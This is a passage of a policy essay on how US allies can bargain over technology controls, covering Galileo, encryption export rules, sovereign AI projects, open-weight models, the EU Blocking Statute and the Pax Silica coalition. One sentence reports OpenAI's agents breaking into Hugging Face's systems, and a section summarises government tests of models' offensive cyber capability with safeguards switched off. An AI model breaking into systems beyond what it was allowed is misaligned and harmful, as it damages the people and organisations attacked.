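American negotiators first argued that a modernised GPS would be enough for Europe, and then that Galileo should be a subordinate part of GPS. Lewis writes that in 2003 they recognised they could not stop a determined Europe, and turned to making the two systems compatible. The *Joint Statement between the European Commission (EC) and the United States* (2004) set out most of the terms in February, and the two sides signed an agreement in June. AINonline's *Agreement on Galileo seen as enhancing GPS* (2007) adds that, as part of undisclosed bargaining, the United States supplied caesium atomic clocks, which it normally kept under very tight export control.

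| Issue | What Europe accepted | What the United States accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Military signals | Moving its encrypted government signal clear of the M-code | An independent European system with an encrypted signal of its own |
| Civilian signals | BOC(1,1), a common design that Washington had proposed | The same design on future GPS satellites |
| Trade | No discrimination against American companies | No discrimination against European companies |
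| Technology | No transfers to third countries without the supplier's permission | Supplying the atomic clocks |

In Lewis's view, Washington had in effect accepted Europe's signal structure as the international standard in return for protection of the M-code. Civilians also gained, because one receiver could now use both systems. One official said in Times Higher Education's *U.S., EU to Sign Landmark GPS-Galileo Agreement* that if either system failed, the user would not notice.

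Europe obtained all this before the first Galileo test satellite was launched in December 2005. A funded and believable plan was enough to change the American position, but Europe also had an unusual advantage, because its chosen frequencies would have created a military problem that Washington could not solve without European help. Losing GPS customers would have given the Pentagon much less reason to negotiate, because GPS was free to use.

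Europe's independent satellite navigation system, Galileo, took far longer and cost far more than planned. Private investors were supposed to pay at least two-thirds of the construction cost, but the partnership collapsed and European taxpayers took over. Galileo began limited services in December 2016, eight years late, and the first full set of satellites cost about €10 billion. In 2010 the think tank Open Europe estimated the total cost over 20 years of operation at €22.2 billion, against an original estimate of €7.7 billion.

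A jointly owned alternative protects a government only while that government remains a member. Britain helped pay for Galileo but lost access to the encrypted signal when it left the EU. It studied building its own system, at a projected cost of £5 billion, and dropped the plan in September 2020.

### Encryption the controls could not contain

In the early 1990s the United States classed strong encryption as a munition. Companies could easily export mass-market software only if its secret keys were no longer than 40 bits. Each extra bit doubles the number of possible keys. A computer testing a billion keys a second would take about 18 minutes to try every 40-bit key, more than two years to try every 56-bit key, and many times the age of the universe to try every 128-bit key.

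Strong encryption spread abroad despite US export controls. In 1991 the American programmer Phil Zimmermann released Pretty Good Privacy, a free encryption program that soon circulated on the internet. The controls did not cover printed books, so his supporters published a later version's source code on paper, took it to Europe and scanned it back in. Foreign programmers also wrote their own software from published research. In 1999 researchers at George Washington University counted 805 encryption products from 35 countries outside the United States.

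The Clinton administration offered a compromise called key escrow. People could use strong encryption if an approved body held a spare key that the police or intelligence agencies could obtain with legal authority. The scheme needed allied help, because buyers would otherwise choose foreign products without a spare key.

American officials took the idea to the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a group of mostly wealthy democracies. Britain and France were somewhat sympathetic, but other members resisted. The OECD's guidelines of March 1997 allowed governments to provide for lawful access to keys but did not ask them to. Later that year the European Commission argued that criminals would easily get around such schemes while honest companies bore the cost.

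Washington did better in the Wassenaar Arrangement, CoCom's successor, whose members agreed in December 1998 to control mass-market encryption with keys longer than 64 bits. But the allies refused the special treatment the Americans wanted for products with spare keys, and software in the public domain stayed exempt. Members dropped the 64-bit limit two years later.

By then the United States had largely given up restricting encryption exports. In September 1999 it announced that it would let companies export retail encryption of any strength to most countries after one technical review, and it issued the rule in January 2000. Allied diplomacy does not explain this decision well, since the allies had agreed to stricter controls only nine months earlier. American software companies were losing sales, and more than 250 members of the House of Representatives had sponsored a bill to end most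 of the controls.

The courts added to the pressure. In May 1999 a federal appeals panel ruled for Daniel Bernstein, a mathematician who wanted to publish encryption code, finding that the licensing rules violated freedom of speech. The full court then agreed to rehear the case, so the government had not yet lost but still faced a serious legal risk.

Allies mattered in two narrower ways. They refused to make key escrow a common rule, which kept products without it on the market and strengthened American companies' complaints about foreign competition. Then, in June 2000, the EU removed most licensing for encryption sold within the bloc and to ten close partners. In July, Washington offered its own exporters similar freedom in the EU and eight other countries so that they could compete. Here allied policy clearly changed an American rule, but only after the main loosening of American controls.

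Woodward and Rogoyski see the same weakness in controls on AI models whose developers have published the weights, because anyone can copy the weights at almost no cost. The comparison is limited because a 1990s home computer could run Pretty Good Privacy, whereas the largest AI models need dozens of expensive chips, most of them American-designed.

### What training at the frontier costs

The cost of a frontier model's final training run has grown by a factor of about 2.4 a year since 2016, according to estimates by the research group Epoch AI that Woodward and Rogoyski cite. On that trend, the largest runs will cost more than $1 billion by 2027. A cluster of 100,000 AI chips costs roughly $3 billion to $5 billion and needs 130 to 180 megawatts of power, though these figures are partly based on a consultancy's estimates.

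Better algorithms halve the computing needed for a given level of performance about every eight months, so an ally could match a two-year-old model with about an eighth of the original computing. Over the same two years, however, the cost of a new frontier training run would rise almost sixfold, at 2.4 times a year.

South Korea's A.X K1 gives an idea of what a serious national effort can do. A consortium led by SK Telecom trained the model from scratch in about 73 days, on at most 1,536 Nvidia chips. It has 519 billion parameters, or weights, of which 33 billion are active at a time, and it learned from about 10 trillion tokens, or fragments of text. A common rule of thumb allows six operations per active parameter per token:

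6 × 33 billion × 10 trillion ≈ 2 × 10^24 operations

That is about 2 per cent of the 10^26 operations at which the AI Diffusion Rule began to control model weights. Britain's largest public AI computer, Isambard-AI, draws about 5 megawatts, while a frontier training cluster draws 25 to 35 times as much. British officials do not claim that their spending will bring Britain level with American developers.

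### Who supplies national AI projects

Governments have been starting national AI projects quickly. The Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, counted 139 government-backed projects in 56 jurisdictions in the April 2026 edition of its Sovereign AI Index, according to Consensus Drift's *Open Weights and Sovereign AI*. The August update listed 184, in 67 countries and the EU.

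Investment in sovereign AI is much more concentrated than the projects are. In CNAS's *The Rise of Sovereign AI*, the ten largest spenders account for about 90 per cent of disclosed investment, and the United Arab Emirates and Japan alone for nearly two-thirds. These totals include announced plans as well as money already spent, so they overstate what governments have built.

About 63 per cent of the projects have a disclosed foreign partner, and four-fifths of those involve an American company. American companies therefore take part in about half of all the projects. Nvidia supplies chips to 45 per cent of the infrastructure projects. CNAS concludes that a government that builds a national data centre to escape American cloud companies usually comes to depend on the United States in another way.

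The exchange can still be worthwhile, because chips that a government already owns go on working if Washington refuses to license the next shipment. That protection weakens if a foreign company operates the data centre. *How Sovereign Is Sovereign Compute?* (Richardson, Yi and colleagues, 2025) covers 775 data-centre projects outside the United States. American companies operated 18 per cent of them, accounting for 48 per cent of the total investment. Washington can give orders to these companies even when the computers are in Frankfurt or Mumbai. The data end in 2024, and the American share of investment could be higher because projects with no identifiable operator made up another 36 per cent.

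Most governments that want a national AI model adapt someone else's. Three-fifths of the foreign models they start from are American, according to CNAS's *Sovereign AI’s Second Wave Is Coming Into View* (2026), and Chinese models now appear in projects in six countries. About 40 per cent of national model projects start from scratch, partly because governments fear losing foreign suppliers. All of the national models lag far behind the frontier, though some are good at particular tasks. The Swiss canton of Ticino adapted one, Apertus, to translate confidential documents, and the adapted version translates them better than one of Meta's models.

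### Running a model at home

A government can avoid the cost of training a frontier model by running an open-weight model, one whose developer has published the weights. The developer cannot switch off a downloaded copy. Woodward and Rogoyski estimate that a national facility to run such models for government and critical infrastructure would cost from tens of millions to the low hundreds of millions of dollars.

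The Chinese company Moonshot AI announced Kimi K3, one of the largest open-weight models, in July 2026 and later published its weights. At one byte for each of its 2.8 trillion parameters, the weights take up 2,800 gigabytes, enough to fill 35 Nvidia H100s with 80 gigabytes of memory each. The model also needs working memory, and Moonshot recommends at least 64 chips. A ministry or a large bank could afford that, but serving thousands of simultaneous users would require many copies of the model.

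In the *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), British and American government testers compared Kimi K3 with the leading closed models, which run only on their developers' servers or those of approved partners. The main results come from two tests. In one, the models had to exploit 41 known flaws in the software the Chrome browser uses to run web pages' code. In the other, they had to carry out a 32-step attack on a simulated company network, which would take a human expert about 20 hours.

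| Result | Kimi K3 | Most capable American models |
|---|---|---|
| Flaws exploited far enough to run any code on the target | 0 of 41 | 20 of 41 on average |
| Steps completed in the network attack | 17 of 32 on average | 28.5 of 32 on average |
| Complete network attacks | 1 in 10 attempts | 6 and 7 in 10 attempts |

Kimi K3 was still well ahead of GLM-5.2, which averaged 11 steps and had been the best open-weight model for cyber work a month earlier. Clark (2026) reported in *Import AI 465* that Britain's AI Security Institute had separately found that the gap between open and closed models on cyber tasks was shrinking during 2026.

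The comparison probably overstates how much worse the fallback would be for an ordinary user. The testers switched off the American models' safeguards, but the public versions refuse many cyber requests. Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting attacks. An allied hospital that had only the public version of a closed model would therefore lose less by switching than the table suggests, while a cyber agency with trusted access to the full version would lose more.

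The assessment was preliminary and used only a few tests. The simulated network had no active defenders and did not penalise noisy attacks, so one success in ten is weak evidence of what would happen on a well-guarded network. It also tested attack, while an ally mostly wants a fallback for defence. Woodward and Rogoyski point out that sorting security logs and deciding which flaws to patch first do not need a frontier model. Hugging Face used open-weight models in its defence when OpenAI's agents broke into its systems in July, according to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*.

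These results are as of July 2026. Chinese developers have since released newer open-weight models, and the leading closed models have also improved. By December, GPT-6 Astra and its successor were taking over a harder simulated network in every completed run.

### Two governments that could close the route

The US government was reportedly considering restrictions on Chinese open-weight models in July. On 22 July an association of small technology companies urged officials to preserve access to models already available worldwide. Two days later Microsoft, Nvidia, Meta and others argued publicly that defenders need open models as capable as those attackers use. OpenAI and Anthropic, which sell closed models, were arguing the opposite in Washington that week, according to Woodward and Rogoyski.

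An American ban could not erase a copy on a French government server, but it could stop American cloud companies from hosting the model. Most organisations would rent a model of Kimi K3's size from a specialised provider instead of running it themselves. The figures from Richardson and colleagues suggest how many foreign data centres such a ban might reach. Woodward and Rogoyski therefore advise governments to store the weights at home, with enough computing power to run them.

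Beijing could also stop Chinese companies from publishing their next models, for example if someone used an earlier one to attack Chinese interests. Allies would keep the copies they had, but those would fall further behind each year. A government that relied on them would depend on Beijing instead of Washington, though less heavily, because China could withhold future models but not disable existing ones.

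### Whether a fallback earns better terms

Supporters of national AI can point to Galileo, where American officials became more flexible once they believed that Europe would build it. Emmanuel Macron's warning that customers would abandon unreliable American AI is also more credible if those customers have an alternative. CNAS, a Washington think tank, advises the US government to make access to American AI more predictable, because even the closest allies will not accept complete dependence. The administration has not adopted this advice as a rule.

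Even a modest fallback can help in a short dispute. A country whose hospitals and cyber defenders can manage for a month with an older model has less reason to accept bad terms in the first week. But Stanford FSI's *AI Sovereignty, Diffusion, and Risk* warns that a country may be able to use its leverage only once before AI providers diversify away from it.

Critics reply that an ally can spend heavily and gain neither independence nor influence. The United Arab Emirates has been one of the two largest investors, but its spending increased its need for American hardware. It still needed American licences for its chips and accepted limits on its cooperation with China. Woodward and Rogoyski add that a country with a small budget would almost certainly get more protection today from basic cyber security than from training a model.

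The analogy between Galileo and a national AI model is weaker than its supporters suggest. Once Galileo's satellites were working, it was as useful as GPS for finding a position, whereas a national AI model starts to fall behind the frontier as soon as it is finished. Europe also had bargaining power because the Pentagon wanted it to vacate frequencies it planned to use for Galileo. A national AI model gives a country no comparable bargaining power unless it becomes good enough at hacking for Washington to want a say in its release.

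No public evidence shows that a national AI project has changed an American decision about access. The EU's substitute during the June 2026 cut-off was also American, so that episode was not a test of an independent fallback. The main reason to run stored open-weight models is therefore that they can limit the damage from a cut-off at a moderate price, whether or not Washington offers better terms.

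Training frontier models would take the combined budgets of many countries. The EU hopes to mobilise €200 billion for AI, partly to build four or five sites with about 100,000 chips each. Elon Musk's company already runs about 550,000 chips at one American site, Colossus 2. The European sites would still have to import their chips.

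## Acting together: blocking laws, coalitions and separate deals

Governments that cannot afford a frontier model alone can pool their budgets, and they can also pool their bargaining power. A lead state that ignores a protest from one ally may give way when ten protest together. But the lead state can offer one of the ten a private deal, so each government has to guess whether another will accept first.

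### How one exemption breaks a coalition

The numbers in this example are invented. Three allies would each lose 30 under an export control. If all three refuse to cooperate, the lead state softens the control and each loses 10. But the lead state offers one exemption to whichever ally accepts first. That ally still loses 5, because it must promise something in return. The other two are too weak to resist without it and lose 30 each.

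| What the allies do | Loss to the ally that signs | Loss to each other ally | Total loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| All three refuse | – | 10 | 30 |
| One takes the exemption | 5 | 30 | 65 |

An ally that expects the others to hold out does better by signing, because it loses 5 instead of 10. If it fears that another ally is about to sign, signing first means losing 5 instead of 30. All three therefore rush to sign, but only one can succeed. If each is equally likely to be first, its expected loss is (5 + 30 + 30) / 3, or about 21.7, more than twice the 10 it would have lost if all three had refused.

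The exemption can break the coalition even if it is worse than the joint terms. Suppose an ally that signs loses 15. If an ally thinks another will sign first with probability p, its expected loss from waiting is 10 + 20p, which is more than 15 once p exceeds one in four. The lead state can easily create that much distrust by talking to each government separately.

Allies can stay united by penalising separate deals. In the first version of the example, any penalty above 5 for signing alone would remove the incentive to do so. EU members have a similar constraint on tariffs, which only the Union can negotiate, but each member still issues its own export licences and runs its own defence policy. Japan and the Netherlands have no comparable rule between them, and neither do the Gulf states when they bargain for chips.

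### How the Blocking Statute works

In 1982 Britain and France each ordered companies to ignore the American pipeline sanctions. The EU's Blocking Statute of November 1996 gave such orders a common legal basis. It applies only to foreign laws that the EU lists in an annex, and the laws listed in 1996 were all American.

A European company must tell the Commission within 30 days if a listed law affects its interests. It may not comply with that law unless the Commission authorises it to because disobeying would seriously damage the company or the EU. European courts must refuse to enforce foreign judgments based on the law. A company that loses money because of the law can sue whoever caused the loss and recover the money from their assets in Europe. Each member state sets its own penalties for breaking the statute.

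### Cuba: waivers that lasted until 2019

The EU wrote the statute mainly in response to the Helms-Burton Act, which President Clinton signed in March 1996 after Cuba shot down two small planes belonging to an exile group. Title III of the act let Americans whose property Cuba had confiscated sue foreign companies that profited from it. Title IV barred those companies' executives from the United States. The president could suspend the right to sue for six months at a time.

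The EU began a complaint at the World Trade Organization (WTO) in May, and in mid-July its foreign ministers agreed on a list of possible countermeasures. Clinton suspended the lawsuits the same week. In November the WTO set up a panel to judge the complaint, and the EU adopted the Blocking Statute two days later. Canada and Mexico also passed blocking laws.

The United States replied that the act concerned national security and that the WTO had no authority to judge it. Any ruling would be awkward for the United States. If it lost, it would have to change the law or defy an organisation it had helped to create less than two years earlier. Ignoring the panel would encourage other countries to claim national security when protecting their own industries.

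In April 1997 the EU agreed to suspend its case. The United States said it expected to continue suspending the lawsuits as long as Europe kept promoting democracy in Cuba. In May 1998 it waived penalties on the French oil company Total and its partners for investing in Iran, and promised to ask Congress for the power to waive the visa bans. Congress never granted that power, but presidents of both parties kept suspending the lawsuits until Donald Trump allowed them starting in May 2019.

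On the scale used earlier, Europe obtained softer terms for everyone, since the suspension also protected Canadian and Mexican companies. Clinton might have suspended the lawsuits without European pressure, because his administration had disliked Title III before Cuba shot down the planes. The pressure better explains why six-month suspensions became routine than why he ordered the first one. The WTO case probably had more effect than the blocking statute, which did not stop every company from settling. In 1997 the Italian telephone company STET paid the American group ITT about $25 million over confiscated property in Cuba.

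### Iran: companies that left anyway

In May 2018 President Trump withdrew from the agreement that limited Iran's nuclear programme and announced that American sanctions would return. They included secondary sanctions, which penalise foreign companies for business with Iran that involves no American goods or people. Britain, France and Germany asked for exemptions in June, and Washington refused. In August the EU extended its Blocking Statute to the restored sanctions, so European companies could not legally leave Iran in order to obey them.

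Total left a large gas project that month. It had spent less than €40 million on the project, while American banks took part in 90 per cent of the company's financing operations. Peugeot, Daimler and the shipping company Maersk also withdrew or suspended business. Trade between the EU and Iran fell from about €21 billion in 2017 to about €5 billion in 2019.

SWIFT, the Belgian company that runs the messaging network between banks, cut off Iranian banks in 2012 on the EU's orders. In November 2018 it cut some of them off again, this time against the EU's wishes, after American officials threatened it with sanctions. The threat was enough without the EU's agreement, although Farrell and Newman had argued that Washington could use the network against others only while its allies agreed.

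Washington also made separate deals, giving six-month waivers to eight buyers of Iranian oil, including Italy, Greece, Japan and South Korea, but none to Britain, France or Germany. Those three governments set up a company called INSTEX to let European firms trade with Iran without American banks. It completed one transaction, for medical goods, and closed in 2023.

The biggest difference between the two disputes was what the president wanted. Clinton already wanted to avoid enforcing Title III, and European pressure helped him do so. Trump wanted foreign companies to leave Iran, and no powerful official in his administration quietly agreed with Europe. The EU also brought no WTO case in 2018 that Trump could have settled by granting waivers.

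Companies also faced different threats. Under Helms-Burton, a hotel chain in Havana risked being sued and having its executives lose their visas. A bank that defied the Iran sanctions could lose access to dollars, and the French bank BNP Paribas had paid almost $9 billion in 2014 for breaking American sanctions on several countries. German law set a maximum fine of €500,000 for breaking the Blocking Statute, and a company that wanted to avoid the fine could say it was leaving Iran for commercial reasons.

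The EU's highest court made that excuse harder to use in 2021. The case concerned Deutsche Telekom's German subsidiary, which had cancelled an Iranian bank's telephone and internet contracts. The court ruled that a company normally need not explain such a cancellation, but if the evidence suggests it was obeying a listed American law, it has to prove it had another reason. Judges must also consider whether keeping the contract would cost the company too much, and Deutsche Telekom earned about half its revenue in the United States.

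If the EU listed the MATCH Act under its blocking statute, ASML would be closer to Total's position than to that of a hotel chain in Cuba, because it depends on American components. The statute could forbid ASML to obey an American order to stop servicing machines in China, but it could not replace the parts that Washington might then withhold. The Commission would probably have to authorise ASML to comply with the act, which would leave the act's effect on China unchanged.

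### What the Anti-Coercion Instrument adds

Since December 2023 the EU has also been able to retaliate against the foreign government itself. Its Anti-Coercion Instrument applies when a country restricts trade or investment, or threatens to, to make the EU or a member state change a policy. The Commission investigates, normally for up to four months. Member governments then have eight to ten weeks to decide by qualified majority (at least 15 of the 27, representing at least 65 per cent of the EU's population) whether coercion has occurred.

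If talks with the foreign government fail, the Commission can propose tariffs, limits on exports and investment, or exclusion from public contracts. It can also restrict services and intellectual property rights, and these restrictions would matter more to American technology companies than a tariff on goods. The Blocking Statute, by contrast, subjects European companies to conflicting demands from two governments and leaves them to bear the consequences.

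The MATCH Act appears to fit the instrument's definition of coercion well, because it threatens Dutch trade unless the Netherlands adopts particular export controls. The EU might not finish in time, because the investigation and vote together could take about 180 days, and the Senate bill gives allies only 150 unless officials extend the deadline. The EU could start before the bill passes, since the instrument also covers threats, but it would have to call the bill coercive while still hoping to persuade Congress to change it.

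Blocking the decision takes a large group of governments, so it is harder for Washington to defeat the EU by exempting only one. France raised the possibility of using the instrument in January 2026, when Trump threatened tariffs on eight European countries over Greenland. He dropped the threat within days, after talks with NATO's secretary general and a fall in American share prices, so the episode did not test whether a majority would vote to retaliate.

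### Pax Silica

The largest AI coalition that allies have joined is Pax Silica, which the US State Department launched in December 2025 to secure the minerals, chips, energy and data centres that AI needs. Australia, Britain, Israel, Japan, Singapore and South Korea signed its declaration with the United States at the first summit. The Netherlands and the United Arab Emirates attended without signing, according to KBS World's *US-Led AI Supply Chain Coalition Resolves to Pursue Cooperation*. The Emirates soon became the ninth signatory, after Qatar, as Computer Weekly's *UAE signs Pax Silica declaration to advance AI-era security* reported.

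In March 2026 European governments refused to let the Commission open talks on joining Pax Silica, according to InfoCom's *Οι ΗΠΑ πιέζουν την ΕΕ για ένταξη στο Pax Silica* (2026). Jacob Helberg of the State Department, who runs the coalition, was then touring Europe to win support while saying that the AI Act kills innovation. Sweden had already signed on its own. Each separate signature made a joint European refusal less useful, because Washington could build the coalition without the governments that stayed out.

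The governments gave provisional consent in early June. On 23 June the EU, Germany, Greece and the Netherlands signed the Pax Silica declaration in Washington, according to XYZ's *UE podpisała deklarację w sprawie przystąpienia do amerykańskiej inicjatywy Pax Silica*. The European Commission's notice, *Commission signs Pax Silica declaration* (2026), presents the signing as a contribution to Europe's technological sovereignty. Helberg told the Financial Times that "digital sovereignty" could push states into duplicated and inefficient investment, and offered Pax Silica as an alternative to UN plans that stress such sovereignty.

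By August the coalition had grown to 24 countries plus the EU and Taiwan, according to Bean's *The Purpose and Promise of Pax Silica*. Canada and Mexico were still not members.

The *Pax Silica Declaration* is short and creates no legal duties. Members share a vision of cooperation on everything from minerals to "frontier foundation models". They promise to "endeavor to provide access to trusted partners" to the full range of AI technology, without saying who decides which partners are trusted. They also call for cooperation in enforcing "our respective policies" on sensitive technology, so each government keeps its own controls. The text gives members no vote on American controls and no right to advance notice of them.

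Membership did not bring such a right in practice either. Britain, Japan and South Korea had been members for six months when the Commerce Department cut off Anthropic's models in June. IO+'s *Netherlands joins Pax Silica amid ASML export control row* (2026) noted that the Dutch joined during the visit on which Sjoerdsma was lobbying against the MATCH Act. Congress went on with the bill. The Emirates and Qatar did obtain chips, but through separate agreements with Washington.

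Each partner in the coalition signs the common declaration and then makes its own agreements with the United States. Bean, a fellow at the think tank ORF America, sees an advantage in this hub-and-spoke design because it lets Washington use what each country does best. For an ally that wants to bargain collectively, the design is a weakness because it gives members little occasion to agree on demands of their own. The declaration binds nobody, so infoLibre's *La Unión Europea se une a la Pax Silica* exaggerates in calling European membership an advanced form of vassalage, but the European signers also obtained no specific promise in return.

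The coalition has also produced few results. In March, the State Department announced plans to put $250 million into a Pax Silica fund, but Bureaucracy Times' *Ten Nations Agree to Secure AI Supply Chains* (2026) could not establish how much money Congress had approved or officials had spent. A planned $50 million system would verify cargo, starting in Panama, and speed up trusted shipments. Bean points out that the system's tracking data could also help enforce export controls. Members could therefore help Washington enforce rules they had no part in writing.

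### The declaration of November 2026

The first reports of the San Francisco Declaration of 15 November described an accord among nine governments. EconoTimes' *United States Joins Eight Partners in AI Safeguard Accord* (2026) took that count from the Financial Times. The State Department's release lists ten: the United States and nine partners. Tulsa Today's *Secure Foundations* (2026) reproduces the release and the declaration's full text. All ten governments already belonged to Pax Silica.

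The declaration mainly defines what the signatories want to protect. Sensitive technologies include goods, software, materials and knowledge that would give "hostile actors" a meaningful military or intelligence advantage if they stole or acquired them. They also include technology whose unauthorised transfer or misuse could pose significant security risks. Critical infrastructure includes the digital platforms that manage ports, power supplies and networks.

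The definition of sensitive technology is broad enough to cover a frontier model, so a signatory may find it harder to argue later that Washington should not restrict one. The preamble recognises the importance of "mutually beneficial access to emerging technologies", but the text gives no signatory a right to that access. It also contains no duty to consult before imposing a new control and no procedure for resolving disputes.

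The declaration also supports coordinated efforts against "economic coercion". *Beijing Bristles As US, 9 Allies Sign AI Supply Chain Pact* (Tseng, 2026) notes that the declaration does not name China. A Dutch minister could therefore quote the phrase against the MATCH Act if the Netherlands signed, but the declaration provides no forum for the complaint.

Working groups may yet give allies a place to exert influence together. The State Department proposed five, and officials at the signing discussed what they could deliver within six months, according to WAM's *Omran Sharaf participates in Pax Silica Founders Retreat in San Francisco* (2026). Risse-Kappen's work on the Cold War gives some reason to expect regular meetings of this kind to give allies influence. But the State Department, which convenes them, controls neither chip licensing nor the MATCH Act.

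### Proposals for a coalition of middle powers

Some allied leaders want to organise without Washington. In January 2026 Canada's prime minister, Mark Carney, told the World Economic Forum in Davos that middle powers had to act together. He warned that governments negotiating one by one with a dominant state end up competing to be the most accommodating. The allies in the invented example do this when they race for the exemption.

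In theory, such a coalition would have strong bargaining power. Its members could together supply the most advanced lithography machines, most of the memory used with AI chips and most of the chips themselves, and offer access to the large European market. American companies could not quickly replace all of these. The members could demand, for example, that the US government give notice before cutting off their access to a model or consult them before extending a control to their exports.

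Researchers doubt that the members could agree on much. According to Schwab and colleagues' review of research, Chatham House argues that global coordination on AI is blocked as long as private companies hold the data on what models can do, great powers compete and institutions cannot enforce their decisions. Chatham House expects an opening for coordination only after an AI crisis that crosses borders. In a more hopeful account from the same review, governments would converge through practice, as voluntary testing and shared standards gradually came to work like regulation.

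The June cut-off was a crisis of access rather than safety. It hit many allies at once, but they made no common demand. Britain sought its own exemption, the EU held its own talks with OpenAI and Anthropic, and Carney advised diversification. An executive at the Canadian AI company Cohere told Axios that governments were concluding they would join Pax Silica, work with American technology where they could, and "build around what we can't".

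Allies' interests differ even when they all object to the same government's actions. The Netherlands wants ASML to keep selling to China. South Korea and Taiwan earn money when Nvidia sells there, and the Gulf states want more chips for themselves. Britain cares most about testing and using new models. Washington can satisfy one of these aims without addressing the others, so it can easily offer an ally a separate deal. Some allies also compete directly. Japan's Nikon, for example, could gain from controls that hurt ASML more than they hurt Nikon.

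Security dependence makes a joint threat even harder. Taiwan's factories are probably the coalition's strongest asset, but Taiwan also needs American support more than almost any other member. South Korea and Japan host American troops and face nuclear-armed neighbours. A threat by these governments to interrupt chip or memory supplies would be barely credible, and without them the coalition's leverage would come mostly from European equipment and the European market.

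Other EU governments have joined the Dutch in pressing Washington over the MATCH Act, according to Omroep Brabant's *Kamer schrijft opvallende brief aan collega's in Washington over ASML*. Japan has not joined them in public. If Japan adopted matching controls before the Netherlands did, the bill would exempt Japanese companies from American enforcement, and the Dutch would face the deadline without the other main supplier of chipmaking equipment.

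Allies could more easily unite behind a request for advance notice, because it would not require them to agree about China or threaten anyone. Governments that want chips would benefit as much as those that want models. Washington could still object that notice gives smugglers and hostile intelligence services time to act. The allies could then propose a shorter notice period for emergencies, or confidential notice to governments only.
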